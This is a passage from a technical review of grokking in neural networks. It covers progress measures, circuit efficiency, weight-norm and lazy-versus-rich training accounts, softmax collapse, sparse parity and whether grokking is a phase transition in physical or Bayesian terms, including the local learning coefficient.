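During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is fitting its training sums without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, the training and test losses barely move, but excluded loss climbs steadily because the network relies increasingly on the algorithm for its training sums. During cleanup, the weights concentrate much more on a few frequencies, and the network finally performs well on unseen sums.

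All five seeds finished memorising at around epoch 1,400. The later phases came at different times in different runs.

The gradual rise in excluded loss counts against one early explanation of grokking, that training moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. If that were true, there would be no reason to expect thousands of epochs of steady progress beforehand.

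### Why test accuracy jumps last

For most of the plateau, the network contains two partial solutions, and its logits are the sum of their contributions. Both favour the right answer on sums in the training set, so one can grow while the other shrinks without much change in the training loss. Nanda and Lieberum say they were surprised that the network can move between the two so smoothly.

On an unseen sum, the algorithm gives the right answer the highest score, but the memorising part was never fitted to that sum and adds more or less arbitrary scores. Chughtai and colleagues, summarising the work, say this noise heavily hampers the general algorithm. Test accuracy stays low until the algorithm is strong enough, and the noise weak enough, for the right answer to have the highest total score.

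Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing all but the key frequencies from the logits during training. Accuracy on unseen sums improved, so the network had learned a better solution than its unmodified outputs showed.

Weight decay would explain why the memorising part then disappears. The completed algorithm reaches the same training loss with smaller weights. Once it can answer the training sums by itself, the memorised solution does little to lower the loss, so weight decay removes it. The sharp drop in the sum of squared weights fits this account. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never generalised, although Power and colleagues had seen grokking with weight decay turned off.

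The stages of forming and cleaning up are less distinct than their names suggest. Restricted loss keeps falling throughout cleanup, so the algorithm is still getting stronger while the noise disappears. In their earlier account, Nanda and Lieberum describe a rapid improvement in the algorithm's own performance, with test loss improving slightly later. The measures firmly support the claim that the mechanism starts to form long before the jump, but give less support to the idea that it was already complete and only the noise had to be removed. He et al. also divide grokking into three stages, but describe them as memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay removes residual noise and refines the waves.

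### What the measures cannot do

The analysis took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues say that analyzing larger models would require automated methods and task-independent progress measures. In a later review of the project, Nanda wrote that its techniques were very specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models.

Grokking does not always follow a long period of hidden progress, at least not one that restricted and excluded loss can detect. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted these measures to another simple task, deciding whether two numbers have the same parity. They knew the rule exactly and could isolate its contribution to the output, as Nanda and colleagues had done for addition. In the four runs they examined, restricted loss plateaued for at least 5,000 epochs and began to fall only about 50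 epochs before test loss.

The measures also can't predict when the jump will come. They show that the network is making progress, but Nanda and colleagues had no theory of how much progress is enough and left prediction to future work.

Some later studies have looked for an earlier signal. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks a quantity based on how the loss varies around the network's current weights. On SCAN, a task of translating simple commands into sequences of actions, the quantity spiked before the jump in 11 of 13 runs. The interval between the spike and the jump made up about half of the training time before the jump at the fastest learning rate and 97 per cent at the slowest. But 12 of the 13 runs grokked, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how often the signal would appear in a network that never generalises.

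In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) judges forecasters mainly by their false alarms. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the best forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the delay, but it failed on runs with altered training conditions. On the algorithmic tasks, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5 per cent. Some networks trained on these tasks built the right internal structure but never generalised, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalising.

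## Why generalisation comes late

Restricted and excluded loss show that a network starts building the general algorithm long before test accuracy jumps. They don't explain why the process takes so long, or why training keeps changing a network that already gets every training answer right. Most of the proposed explanations fit an ordinary grokking curve, so the useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ.

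### Competition under weight decay

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the idea that a network contains both a memorising mechanism and a general one. They call a mechanism efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Once a network answers every training sum correctly, larger logits still lower the loss, while weight decay keeps the weights small. More efficient mechanisms remain stronger when these two pressures balance.

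A network should therefore grok if the general mechanism is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a fixed lookup table for each mechanism, where training could change only the strength of each table. Test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the general table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables could grow equally fast, it fell without delay.

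The theory also predicts a critical dataset size. Memorising should be more efficient on very small training sets, but each additional sum takes more weight to memorise, while an algorithm for addition already covers it. Above the critical size, the algorithm should therefore be more efficient. Varma and colleagues checked this with one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these networks could only memorise. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that relied almost entirely on the wave algorithm did not.

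The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse. If a network that has generalised continues training on a set below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising and should take over again. The researchers trained networks on the full table and then on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect they call *ungrokking*. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay did not change the size at which this happened. Interference from new material cannot explain the loss, because the smaller set contained only sums that the network had already seen.

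Varma and colleagues also looked for networks that would generalise only partly. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples (12 to 16 per cent of the table), at least six ended with middling test accuracy. This is weaker support for the theory, which allowed for such cases but did not require them. They suspect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

The theory doesn't explain why the general mechanism is slower to learn. It also depends on weight decay, but grokking can occur without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient solutions, with weight decay adding to the effect.

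### Weights that are too large

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) gave an earlier explanation based on the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. They trained networks with the norm fixed at different values. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above some threshold. Test loss was lowest in a middle range of norms.

A network that starts with a large norm can thus fit its training data without moving into the range where networks generalise. After that, the training loss provides almost no push, and the norm shrinks only through weight decay or something with a similar effect. If it shrinks from $w_0$ to $w_c$ at a rate $\gamma$, the time needed is

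$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

Halving the weight decay should double the delay before generalisation. Liu and colleagues found this relationship across roughly two orders of magnitude in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used. When they fixed the weight norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

Liu and colleagues used the same reasoning to produce grokking in other tasks. They enlarged the starting weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits and trained it on only 1,000 images, and it generalised long after fitting them. The effect was weaker for networks trained on film reviews and molecules. In modular addition, the starting weights don't need to be enlarged because the norm rises by itself while the network memorises. They argue that a network with disordered embeddings has to learn roughly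 $p^2$ separate cases, compared with roughly $p$ once it has arranged the numbers in a useful order.

But the norm cannot be the whole explanation, as Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. In many networks, multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies all the logits by a common factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Such a network can therefore give the same answers with small weights as with large ones. If large weights delay generalisation, they must do so by changing the course of training.

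### From fixed to changing features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain how this could happen. When the starting weights are large, a relatively small change in them can alter the outputs enough to fit the training data. The network then behaves almost like a linear model around its starting weights $w_0$:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

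In lazy training, the gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ acts as a fixed list of features, and the network learns only how much to weight each one. Training is called rich when the features themselves change. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when its initial features can fit the training data but don't suit the task, and it learns better ones only later.

Multiplying the network's output by a constant changes how lazy training is without changing the starting weights. A smaller constant forces larger changes in the weights, so features should develop sooner. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, a constant of 0.15 nearly eliminated the delay. A small enough constant also removed the delay that Liu and colleagues produced on handwritten digits, although the starting norm was the same. This suggests that a large starting norm matters mainly because it makes training lazy. *Position*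 (2025) lists other changes with the same effect, such as scaling up the target values, and attributes grokking to a poorly chosen starting point.

Kumar and colleagues also produced grokking without weight decay. They trained a small network without attention on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and squared error, and its weight norm rose during training. This is a counterexample to the claim that grokking always requires a falling norm. However, the set-up was unusual because the network trained on 90 per cent of the addition table, which left only about 53 sums for the test.

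Lyu and colleagues proved that the change from lazy to rich training can be sudden when the starting weights are large and weight decay is weak but not zero. If $s$ is the factor that enlarges the starting weights and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, the change comes at about

$$t \approx \frac{\log s}{\lambda}.$$

While the weights are large, small adjustments are enough to fit the data, so weight decay shrinks the weights with little change in their direction. Once they are too small for this, their direction has to change, and the network moves towards solutions that separate right answers from wrong ones by a wide margin relative to the size of the weights.

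The formula has the same form as the one in *Omnigrok*, and the proof gives the missing explanation of why shrinking the weights helps. The proof covers only networks with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. In experiments with a ReLU network on addition modulo 97, larger starting weights and weaker weight decay still lengthened the delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which the network quickly approaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one, with weight decay triggering or speeding up the drift.

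Lazy training and circuit efficiency are compatible explanations. Circuit efficiency explains which solution weight decay eventually favours, and lazy training offers a reason that solution takes longer to learn.

### Do the features really stand still?

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) question how lazy the early phase is. They treated everything before the last layer as the representation, and the last layer as the readout that turns it into logits. At many points in training, they fitted a new readout to the current representation and compared it with the network's own. They also measured how easily the representation separates inputs with different answers.

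On modular addition, composing permutations, and sparse parity, the representation was already improving before test accuracy rose. The readout had adapted faster, and specifically to the training examples. Chou and colleagues present these results as contradicting the lazy-to-rich account. The results do conflict with a sudden switch from fixed to changing features, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that slow feature learning causes the delay. They also agree with the gradual rise in excluded loss that Nanda and colleagues measured.

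Chou and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the handwritten-digit task from *Omnigrok*. The network's representation got worse early in training, which they attribute to the unusual training set-up. If they are right, this network and the addition networks have similar accuracy curves for different reasons, and the digit results are poor evidence for a general theory of grokking.

### Rounding errors and unstable steps

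Training can also stall because computers store numbers with limited precision. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto and colleagues call this failure softmax collapse. Without weight decay, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about one seventeen-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit exceeds the others by about 17, the computed probability can therefore round to 1 and the loss to 0. The example then has almost no effect on training.

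Prieto and colleagues found that transformers and networks without attention could grok without weight decay when softmax collapse was avoided, as expected if the collapse is what prevents generalisation. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers postponed the collapse and gave test accuracy more time to rise. Replacing softmax with StableMax, a function that avoids the extreme values, led to grokking on the standard tasks without any regularisation. Softmax collapse explains why some networks never generalise, but not why generalisation comes late in those that do.

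Another proposal, the slingshot mechanism put forward by Thilak and colleagues in 2022, concerns adaptive optimisers such as Adam. These divide each weight's correction by the typical size of its recent gradients, so steps can remain fairly large even when the gradients are tiny. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), the loss in networks without regularisation spikes while the weight norm grows, and then the norm levels off. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that Thilak and colleagues found that jumps in generalisation accompanied these unstable periods.

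Slingshots cannot be a general cause of grokking. Kumar and colleagues saw grokking with plain gradient descent, which isn't adaptive, and Varma and colleagues saw no slingshots in most of their experiments. Slingshots may still help some networks leave a memorised solution when there is no weight decay.

### Is weight decay necessary?

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation, but several other groups did.

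| Study | Set-up | Result without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer, addition modulo 113, 30% of table | Did not generalise |
| Power and colleagues | Two-layer transformer, division modulo 97, 50% of table | Generalised after close to a million steps |
| Lyu and colleagues | ReLU network without attention, addition modulo 97, 40% of table, plain gradient descent | Generalised gradually, with no sharp jump |
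| Kumar and colleagues | Network without attention, addition modulo 23, 90% of table, squared error | Grokked while the norm rose |
| Prieto and colleagues | Network without attention, three standard tasks, StableMax | Grokked |

These experiments differ in too many ways to identify a single reason for the disagreement. Training length is one likely factor, since Nanda and colleagues' main run lasted 40,000 steps and would have ended before a change as late as the one Power and colleagues saw. Nanda and colleagues also trained on a smaller share of the table, which tends to lengthen the delay.

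The loss function may matter too. Squared error penalises outputs that overshoot their targets, so a network can't keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits, as it can with softmax. Rounding errors could have stopped Nanda and colleagues' transformer before it generalised, and repeating their run with higher precision would test this. Their result shows that this set-up needed regularisation to generalise within the time allowed, but it doesn't show that grokking in general needs it.

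Weight decay, a falling norm and adaptive optimisers are therefore all unnecessary in at least some cases. The more general pattern is that the network quickly fits the training data in a way that doesn't generalise, then slowly moves to a better solution. Weight decay can drive the slow part, but so can the training loss that remains after accuracy reaches 100 per cent.

### Grokking in simpler models

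Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, reproduce this pattern in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, one weak feature that always gives the label away, and many random features unrelated to it. The model is

$$f(x) = u\,v\,x_1 + w\cdot z,$$

where $x_1$ is the useful feature, $z$ contains the random ones, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the weights. The output is linear in the inputs, but the useful feature has two weights multiplied together.

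By chance, the random features are slightly correlated with the training labels, and the model quickly uses them to get most of the labels right. The product $uv$ grows slowly because the correction to each factor depends on the other factor and on the strength of the useful feature, $\varepsilon$. The time needed to learn that feature is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. In experiments with 400 examples and 395 random features, the model grokked without weight decay.

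In this model, generalisation fails altogether when there are more random features than examples. The random features can then fit every label exactly, which leaves no error for the useful feature to correct, and test accuracy ends at chance level. With fewer random features, some error remains and continues to drive learning, so generalisation is only delayed. In *Omnigrok*, by contrast, the training loss is practically flat after memorisation.

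Weight decay can even prevent generalisation here. A weak useful feature needs large weights, so strong weight decay removes it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 360 random features, a weight decay of 0.001 was enough to prevent grokking. This fits the circuit efficiency account, because a general solution that needs large weights is inefficient.

Lyu and colleagues found grokking in two more simple settings. One is a linear classifier built from products of weights. The other is matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a table and is not usually considered a neural network method. These examples rule out any general explanation that relies on attention, Fourier waves or the structure of arithmetic. But all of them multiply trainable weights together, so their training is not linear even when their outputs are.

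### Predicting the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turned the weight-norm account into a numerical forecast. They write $V$ for the sum of squared weights and assume that generalisation comes when $V$ has shrunk from its value at memorisation, $V_{\text{mem}}$, to a threshold $V_\star$:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

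Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Apart from $\kappa$, this is the *Omnigrok* formula in training steps, with a factor of 2 because the norm is squared. The correction $\kappa$ was about 0.24 in one-layer transformers, so their weights shrank at roughly a quarter of the rate expected from weight decay alone.

After fitting the constants at a single setting, Truong and colleagues predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7 per cent. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Repeated runs at a single setting varied by about 20 per cent, so the predictions could hardly have been more accurate. The formula is less useful for deciding whether to continue an unfamiliar run, because using it requires knowing the size of the weights at memorisation, measuring $\kappa$ for the architecture, and assuming that the network will eventually generalise.

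In six runs, they also either froze the norm or turned off weight decay at the moment of memorisation. None of these runs generalised, whereas all three unaltered runs did. Their weights turned by only about 12 degrees, while generalisation seemed to require about 47. This supports the idea that shrinking the weights helps by letting their direction change, although six runs at one setting are a small test.

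Truong and colleagues prevented generalisation by freezing the norm at the large value it had reached during memorisation. *Omnigrok* nearly removed the delay by holding the norm at a small value from the start, so the two results are compatible.

Xu looked for an early sign of generalisation in the curvature of the loss, measured by how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. At the main learning rate, this measure began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before networks generalised. It also grew 30- to 50-fold on operations that the networks never learned, so a rise alone would sometimes wrongly predict generalisation. Networks did not grok when Xu restricted weight changes to the few directions in which the attention weights mostly moved, while artificially increasing the curvature had no effect. The growth in curvature seems to accompany a process that generalisation requires,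 without being enough to cause generalisation.

### When generalisation is lost again

In the explanations based on weight decay, late training leads to a better solution, but this depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which the lazy solution generalises and the later one overfits. The network reached perfect accuracy on both training and test data, then its test accuracy suddenly dropped. They call this *misgrokking*. Unlike ungrokking, it happens without any change to the training set.

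Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, continued standard grokking experiments for much longer than usual and report that generalisation eventually collapsed. They trained a network on handwritten digits for about 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and later fell to about 50 per cent, while training accuracy remained perfect. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost its ability to generalise. The circuit efficiency theory does not predict the collapse in the digit network because it assumes weight decay.

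Adding weight decay reduced the fall in the digit network's test accuracy. Prakash and Martin link the collapse to what they call correlation traps. To find these, they randomly shuffle a weight matrix's entries, which should destroy any learned pattern, and check whether its spectrum still contains unusually large values. The number of traps rose as test accuracy fell, and some traps in the digit network corresponded to particular memorised training images.

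The timing alone does not show that the traps caused the collapse. The digit network also comes from the *Omnigrok* set-up, and Chou and colleagues attribute that set-up's delayed generalisation to its unusual training conditions, so the network's collapse may be weak evidence about other networks. The modular addition result is more relevant to grokking on algorithmic tasks, and Verma saw similar losses in longer runs on such tasks.

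## Whether sudden changes in training are phase transitions

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, but they don't all mean the same thing. Most mean only that a learning curve bends sharply. Physicists mean that a system changes abruptly when a control parameter, such as temperature, passes a critical value, though strictly the change is a jump only in the limit of a very large system. In Bayesian statistics, a phase transition happens when a different solution becomes the most probable as the amount of data grows. A sharp bend in a learning curve isn't evidence of a phase transition in either of the stricter senses.

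### Steady progress under a flat loss

Sparse parity reliably produces sharp bends. The input is a string of $n$ values, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network must learn from examples which $k$ positions count. For example, if the string has four values and only the first and third count, the input (1, −1, −1, 1) has the label 1 × −1 = −1.

The task is hard because a partly correct guess is no better than a wrong one. Someone who guessed the first and second positions would get exactly 8 of the 16 possible strings right, which is chance accuracy. With 50 values and three hidden positions, there are 19,600 possible triples, and only the right one gives better than chance accuracy.

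Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained more than a dozen network designs, including a simplified transformer, on this task. In their main experiments, every step used fresh random examples, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. With almost every design, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly.

Training does not seem to find the right positions by random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, so some runs should finish almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early success in a million runs. The time a run needed also depended mostly on its starting weights and very little on which examples it received.

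The gradient contains information about the hidden positions from the start. In the four-value example, consider a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, with a loss equal to minus the label times the neuron's output. Averaged over the 16 strings, the first training step raises the weights of the two hidden positions by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other two by 1/16 of it, even though one neuron can't compute the parity. In longer strings the difference between these updates is much smaller, roughly $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ for this kind of neuron, so the network needs many examples to distinguish it from noise.

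Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealised network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums together, each containing one hidden position. The weight on each hidden position grows at a rate equal to the product of the other $k-1$ such weights. With three hidden positions and equal starting weights $w_0$, this gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad w(t) = \frac{w_0}{1-w_0t}.$$

The weight would become infinite at time $1/w_0$. It takes half of that time to double and 90 per cent of it to grow tenfold, so nearly all of the growth comes at the end. The researchers proved that, for long strings with three or more hidden positions, such a network's error is at least 49 per cent for almost all of the time before it succeeds. The same equation applies throughout, so the error can drop suddenly without a new process starting.

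In ordinary networks, one of the progress measures was the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It rose gradually while the loss was flat, and it looked different in networks trained on noise.

### A few neurons take over

Barak and colleagues also produced grokking on sparse parity by limiting the number of training examples. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked at which neurons were responsible. They trained a network of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 strings of 40 values, with three hidden positions, and repeated the experiment five times. At many points in training, they removed the neurons with the smallest input weights one by one, as long as the network's predictions stayed the same.

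While the network was memorising, its predictions depended on a large part of it. When test accuracy jumped, the number of neurons needed for its predictions fell to six in three of the runs and eight in the other two. The input weights of these neurons had begun to grow rapidly slightly before the jump, while those of most other neurons shrank. A falling total weight norm, as in the *Omnigrok* account, can therefore hide rapid growth in the part of the network that generalises.

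Eight neurons, one for each combination of values, are enough to compute the parity of three values, and Merrill and colleagues found a construction that needs six. They suspect that the networks use something similar, but a matching size is weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm. A construction with four neurons exists, and none of the five networks learned it.

Their work also suggests that the change from memorising to generalising can happen in stages. In a transformer trained on one of Power and colleagues' addition tasks, accuracy on unseen sums was above chance well before grokking, and it matched the share of test sums $a+b$ whose reverse, $b+a$, was in the training set. The network had apparently learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter before it learned to add.

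Merrill and colleagues call the jump a phase transition, which is accurate if the term means a sharp bend. They observed one set of neurons replacing another during training at a fixed network size. To show a phase transition in the physical sense, they would have had to vary a control parameter and check whether the change became more abrupt in larger systems.

### Control parameters and large systems

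Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain why size matters. Physicists describe a system by an order parameter $\Phi$, a quantity such as density that differs between phases. Its probability is roughly

$$p(\Phi) \propto e^{-d\,S(\Phi)},$$

where $d$ is the size of the system and $S$ is a smooth function that depends on the control parameter. Suppose two values of $\Phi$ differ in $S$ by 0.01. If $d$ is 10, they are almost equally likely. If $d$ is 10,000, one is $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other. When the control parameter moves the lowest point of $S$ from one value to the other, a small system therefore shifts gradually and a very large one jumps. If the two low points are separate, as with water and vapour, the transition is called first-order.

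Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) used two ideas from physics in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, which came before *Omnigrok* and shares some of its authors. One was the phase diagram, which for water shows whether it is ice, liquid or vapour at each temperature and pressure. Their diagram for small networks has as its axes the learning rate and weight decay of the decoder, the part of the network that turns embeddings into an answer. They trained networks at many points on the diagram and recorded how long each took to reach 90 per cent accuracy on training and unseen examples.

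| Region | Training examples | Unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Learned | Learned without a long delay |
| Grokking | Learned | Learned much later |
| Memorisation | Learned | Not learned |
| Confusion | Not learned | Not learned |

In the diagram, grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation, so changing the decoder's learning rate or weight decay can remove the delay. The diagram usefully summarises what happens under different settings, but its regions are not phases in the physicist's sense, because their boundaries depend on the chosen accuracy threshold and on how long a delay must be to count as grokking.

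Their other result used the share of examples in the training set as the control parameter. The task was ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which has 55 different sums if order is ignored. The network adds the embeddings of the two numbers and passes the result to the decoder. If the training set contains both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, the decoder has to give the same answer for both. The simplest way to achieve this is for the two pairs of embeddings to have the same sum:

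$$E_6 + E_8 = E_5 + E_9.$$

Each such pair of training examples adds an equation. Eight independent equations force the ten embeddings to lie at equal intervals along a line, leaving only the line's starting point and spacing free. The network can then answer sums that were not in its training set. Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability that a random training set provides enough equations rises steeply when the set includes around 40 per cent of the sums. In trained networks, the number of training steps needed to form the line also changed sharply near that point. Above it, more data made the line form sooner, which fits the shorter delays that Power and colleagues saw with larger training sets.

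This is closer to a physical phase transition, because a measured property of the network changes sharply at a predicted value of a control parameter. With only ten numbers, though, the result is a steep rise in probability, which is not enough by itself to establish a true jump.

### Grokking without training time

Rubin and colleagues made the most direct comparison with physics. They considered networks trained with random noise until they reach equilibrium, meaning that the weights still fluctuate but their overall distribution no longer changes. In one of their two tasks, the target depends on a single hidden direction in the input, through a straight-line term plus a cubic one. The order parameter is how closely a neuron's weights line up with this direction. The control parameter combines several settings into one number:

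$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the length of the input, $N$ the number of neurons, $\sigma^2$ the strength of the noise, and $\sigma_a^2$ a setting for the typical size of the output weights. More data or less noise increases $u$. When $u$ is below a critical value of about 30.2, every neuron's alignment with the hidden direction fluctuates around zero. At the critical value, Rubin and colleagues predict that some neurons align with that direction while others remain near zero, much as droplets and vapour coexist in compressed steam. In modular addition, their other task, they predict a further phase in which all the neurons have specialised.

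The researchers tested the theory on the cubic task by training 200 networks at each of several sizes. The smallest networks had 700 neurons and trained on 3,000 examples, each with an input of 150 numbers. With these settings, $u$ reaches its critical value when the noise falls to about 0.18. The networks began to learn the cubic term near that point, and the change became sharper as the networks and the data were scaled up together. Such sharpening is expected of a physical phase transition, and a single learning curve could not have shown it.

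It is less clear that this transition is grokking. The theory describes networks at equilibrium, so it includes neither training time nor a delay. For modular addition, it also uses the whole table, which leaves no unseen sums. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking", although they report a gap between training and test performance in networks with finite datasets. They argue that increasing training time and increasing dataset size often have similar effects on networks. This makes the comparison with grokking plausible but does not explain the delay.

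Later authors have sometimes overlooked this limit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a switch that happens as regularisation or training time increases, but training time is not one of the quantities that make up $u$. The paper also calls the result the strongest justification for treating sudden changes in training as genuine phase transitions.

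### Which solution is most probable

The Bayesian sense of the term doesn't involve training either. It starts from a prior probability for every possible setting of the weights. After $n$ examples, the probability of a setting is proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is its average loss on the examples. The total probability of a region of weight space depends on how low the loss is there and on how much of the region has a loss that low.

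The local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$, measures the second factor. Take a solution and consider all nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its own. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

If there is one weight and the loss is $w^2$, the set is the interval from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Its length is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the set is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, $\lambda$ is still 1/2. The LLC is half the number of weights in simple cases, and lower when some weights, or combinations of them, can change without affecting the loss. A low value means that a large volume of nearby weights performs almost as well.

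Neural networks have many such redundant combinations, which break the assumptions of classical statistics. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, covers models of this kind. For large $n$ it gives each region a free energy, which is minus the logarithm of its total unnormalised probability:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

The second term arises because, with $n$ examples, only weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum contribute much. Their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n$. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

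Suppose a simple solution has loss 0.05 and LLC 10, and an exact solution has loss 0 and LLC 30. Their free energies are as follows.

| Examples | Simple solution | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 119 | 207 |
| 3,230 | 242 | 242 |
| 10,000 | 592 | 276 |

With little data, the simple solution is more probable because its larger volume outweighs its errors. The errors add up as the number of examples $n$ grows, and the exact solution becomes more probable at about 3,230 examples. The switch is abrupt. At 3,000 examples the odds are about 25,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution, and at 3,500 they are over 100,000 to 1 against it.

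### The size of the dataset does not change

This switch cannot be the one that happens during grokking. The training set stays the same size throughout a run, so each solution's free energy does not change during training and cannot trigger a jump. The example also moves from a simple solution to a more complex one, while accounts of grokking usually describe a move from complex memorisation to a simpler rule. If both solutions fit the training data perfectly, their $nL$ terms are equal, so the one with the lower LLC is more probable at any large $n$ and there is no critical size.

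Ungrokking is closer to the Bayesian kind of switch, because Varma and colleagues deliberately changed the size of the training set. However, they explained ungrokking in terms of circuit efficiency and did not use the LLC.

Some papers still use the argument about growing datasets to explain changes over time. In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and found that, by their measure, its weights became much more compressible between steps 1,000 and 10,000. As background, they cite the result that probability concentrates on simpler solutions as the number of examples increases. Their measurements may well reflect a real simplification, but the cited result doesn't explain its timing.

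Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, separate the question of which solution is statistically preferred from the question of when training moves from one solution to another. They use the LLC to address the first on a fixed dataset. The second depends on the optimiser, and they study it by experiment. They link the two through the fact that training with small random batches and a constant learning rate can often be approximated as sampling from a Bayesian distribution, but they accept that a full connection remains an open problem.

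### The LLC in quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues worked with two-layer networks that square each neuron's weighted sum, which makes it possible to derive the LLC exactly under certain assumptions. For addition modulo $p$ with $K$ neurons, they obtained

$$\lambda_{\text{general}} = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1), \qquad \lambda_{\text{memorised}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}pK.$$

These formulas do not show that the general solution is simpler. With $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, the formula for the general solution gives 80,896 and the formula for memorisation gives at most 27,136, which would make the general solution more complex. But the two values are not comparable, because the memorisation formula assumes frozen input weights and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also describe the formula for the general solution as a reference value that a trained network may fall below. Their experiments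 confirmed that the LLC of the finished networks grows in proportion to both $p$ and $K$.

They measured the LLC while training networks with 1,024 neurons on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 53, using 100 seeds. After the networks had fitted the training set, the average LLC rose to a peak and then declined while accuracy on unseen sums climbed. The LLC kept falling for some time after training and test accuracy had levelled off. They computed it from the training data alone, so it contained information about generalisation that training accuracy did not.

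Cullen and colleagues compared the local learning coefficient (LLC) with a standard measure of the loss's average curvature. The two rose and fell together until the networks had generalised, after which the LLC continued to fall and the curvature rose. They suggest that late training simplifies the network further while making the loss steeper in the directions that still affect it.

Higher learning rates gave shorter delays and lower peaks in the LLC. This is consistent with the proposed explanation that larger steps help training avoid complex solutions, but the learning rate affects both the delay and the peak, so their correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. The curves fit a gradual move towards a simpler solution at least as well as a sudden switch.

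### How reliable LLC estimates are

Nobody can directly measure the volume of near-optimal weights in a network with thousands of parameters. The usual method, introduced by Edmund Lau and colleagues, starts a random walk at the trained weights. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss, random noise, and a pull back towards the starting point. If the loss rises only a little on average during the walk, many nearby weights must be almost as good as the trained ones, and the estimated LLC is low.

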